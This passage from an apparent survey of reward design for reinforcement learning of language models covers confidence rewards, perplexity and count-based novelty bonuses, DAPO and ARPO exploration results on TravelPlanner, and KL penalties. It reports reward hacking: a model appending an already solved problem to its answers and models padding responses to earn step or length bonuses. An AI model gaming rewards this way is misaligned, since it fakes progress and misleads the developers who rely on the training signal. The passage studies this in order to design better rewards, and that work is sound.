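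Training on a confidence reward can also lead to exploitation that looks more deliberate. Zhao and colleagues ran a version that measured confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training began to append an already solved problem to its answers, as also happened in *ScalePRM*. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. They saw no such exploitation when they used the model being trained to measure its own confidence, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this setup doesn't prevent a slower decline.

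### Rewards for being different

Novelty bonuses reverse the direction. One of the confidence rewards that Zhang and colleagues tested is the average log-probability of a response, $\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y \mid x)$. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, use perplexity as a bonus, which is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y \mid x)\right).$$

The confidence reward and the curiosity bonus depend on the same quantity with opposite signs. A response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and a response with a mean of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. The confidence reward favours the first response, and the curiosity bonus favours the second.

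A perplexity bonus alone would favour gibberish, so it has to be combined with a check of the answer. Dai and colleagues find that their bonus penalises confident errors and encourages variety among correct responses. They add a second bonus based on several estimates of future reward. Where the estimates disagree, the model probably has little experience. In their analysis, they connect this second bonus to visit counts.

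*Count Counts* (2025) adapts count bonuses to reasoning and corrects them for response length. If a response has $H$ steps, each with an independent uncertainty of 1, bonuses of 1 per step add up to $H$, but the standard deviation of the total is only $\sqrt H$. For 100 steps, the bonus should therefore be 10 instead of 100. Without this correction, a response would earn a large bonus just for being long, much as padding earned step rewards.

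Language models also face a version of the noisy TV problem, because they can always write something new. *Count Counts* therefore excludes irrelevant text from the bonus, such as Python code in a maths task where the model can't run it. It also scales the bonus down so that it doesn't outweigh the reward for correct answers.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measures novelty within a batch of responses to the same prompt. It averages the model's internal representation over each response and gives a larger bonus when that average points in an unusual direction. The program standardises the bonus and adds it with a weight of 0.1. If it does this within each batch, the bonus keeps the same spread however similar the responses become. It would then not fade, a weakness it would share with episodic bonuses that restart each episode, although the small weight limits the harm.

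These bonuses are useful only if more variety would still improve the model. We can't tell this from their designs, so a fair test has to compare final task scores with and without the extra exploration.

### Exploring from a model that sometimes succeeds

Wu and colleagues made such a comparison on TravelPlanner, but the methods they used change how the agent collects experience, not the reward. DAPO discards groups of attempts that all earned the same reward. ARPO starts extra attempts from points where the model is uncertain.

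| Model | GRPO | DAPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.1% | 36.9% | 37.5% |
| 3B | 48.2% | 45.6% | 47.5% |
| 7B | 62.8% | 58.4% | 58.3% |

Extra exploration helped only the smallest model. For the 7B model, ARPO used about 50% more computing time than GRPO and finished 4.5 points behind. The two smaller models were trained with the semi-sparse reward and the largest with the dense one, so the reward may explain part of the change at 7B, but it can't explain why the advantage had already disappeared at 3B.

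The success rates after imitation suggest a reason. By the formula for groups of eight, a group has at least one success about 44% of the time at a 6.9% success rate and about 83% of the time at 19.7%. These figures are rough because some requests are much harder than others, but they show how a stronger starting model can partly replace an exploration bonus.

A designer can also make success more common by choosing easier tasks. When Wu and colleagues trained the 3B model only on hard requests, it scored 25.9% on the test. It scored 49.9% when they trained it on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, with the same reward and amount of data. A robot designer could likewise start the arm closer to the drawer, but a language-model developer can often easily produce thousands of tasks of graded difficulty.

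For a model that often succeeds, the greater risk may be that it stops trying alternatives. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which training on checked answers made a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but not when it was allowed many. The model had become better at producing solutions it could already find. A novelty bonus could encourage such a model to keep trying alternatives, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge it helps lead the agent to its first reward.

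A pretrained model also provides the reasonable base policy that Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty requires. Gao, Zhao, Zhang and their respective colleagues all used a KL divergence penalty to discourage the model from moving away from its starting point. At the weights they chose, the penalty did not stop the padding in Gao and colleagues' experiment or the decline in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.
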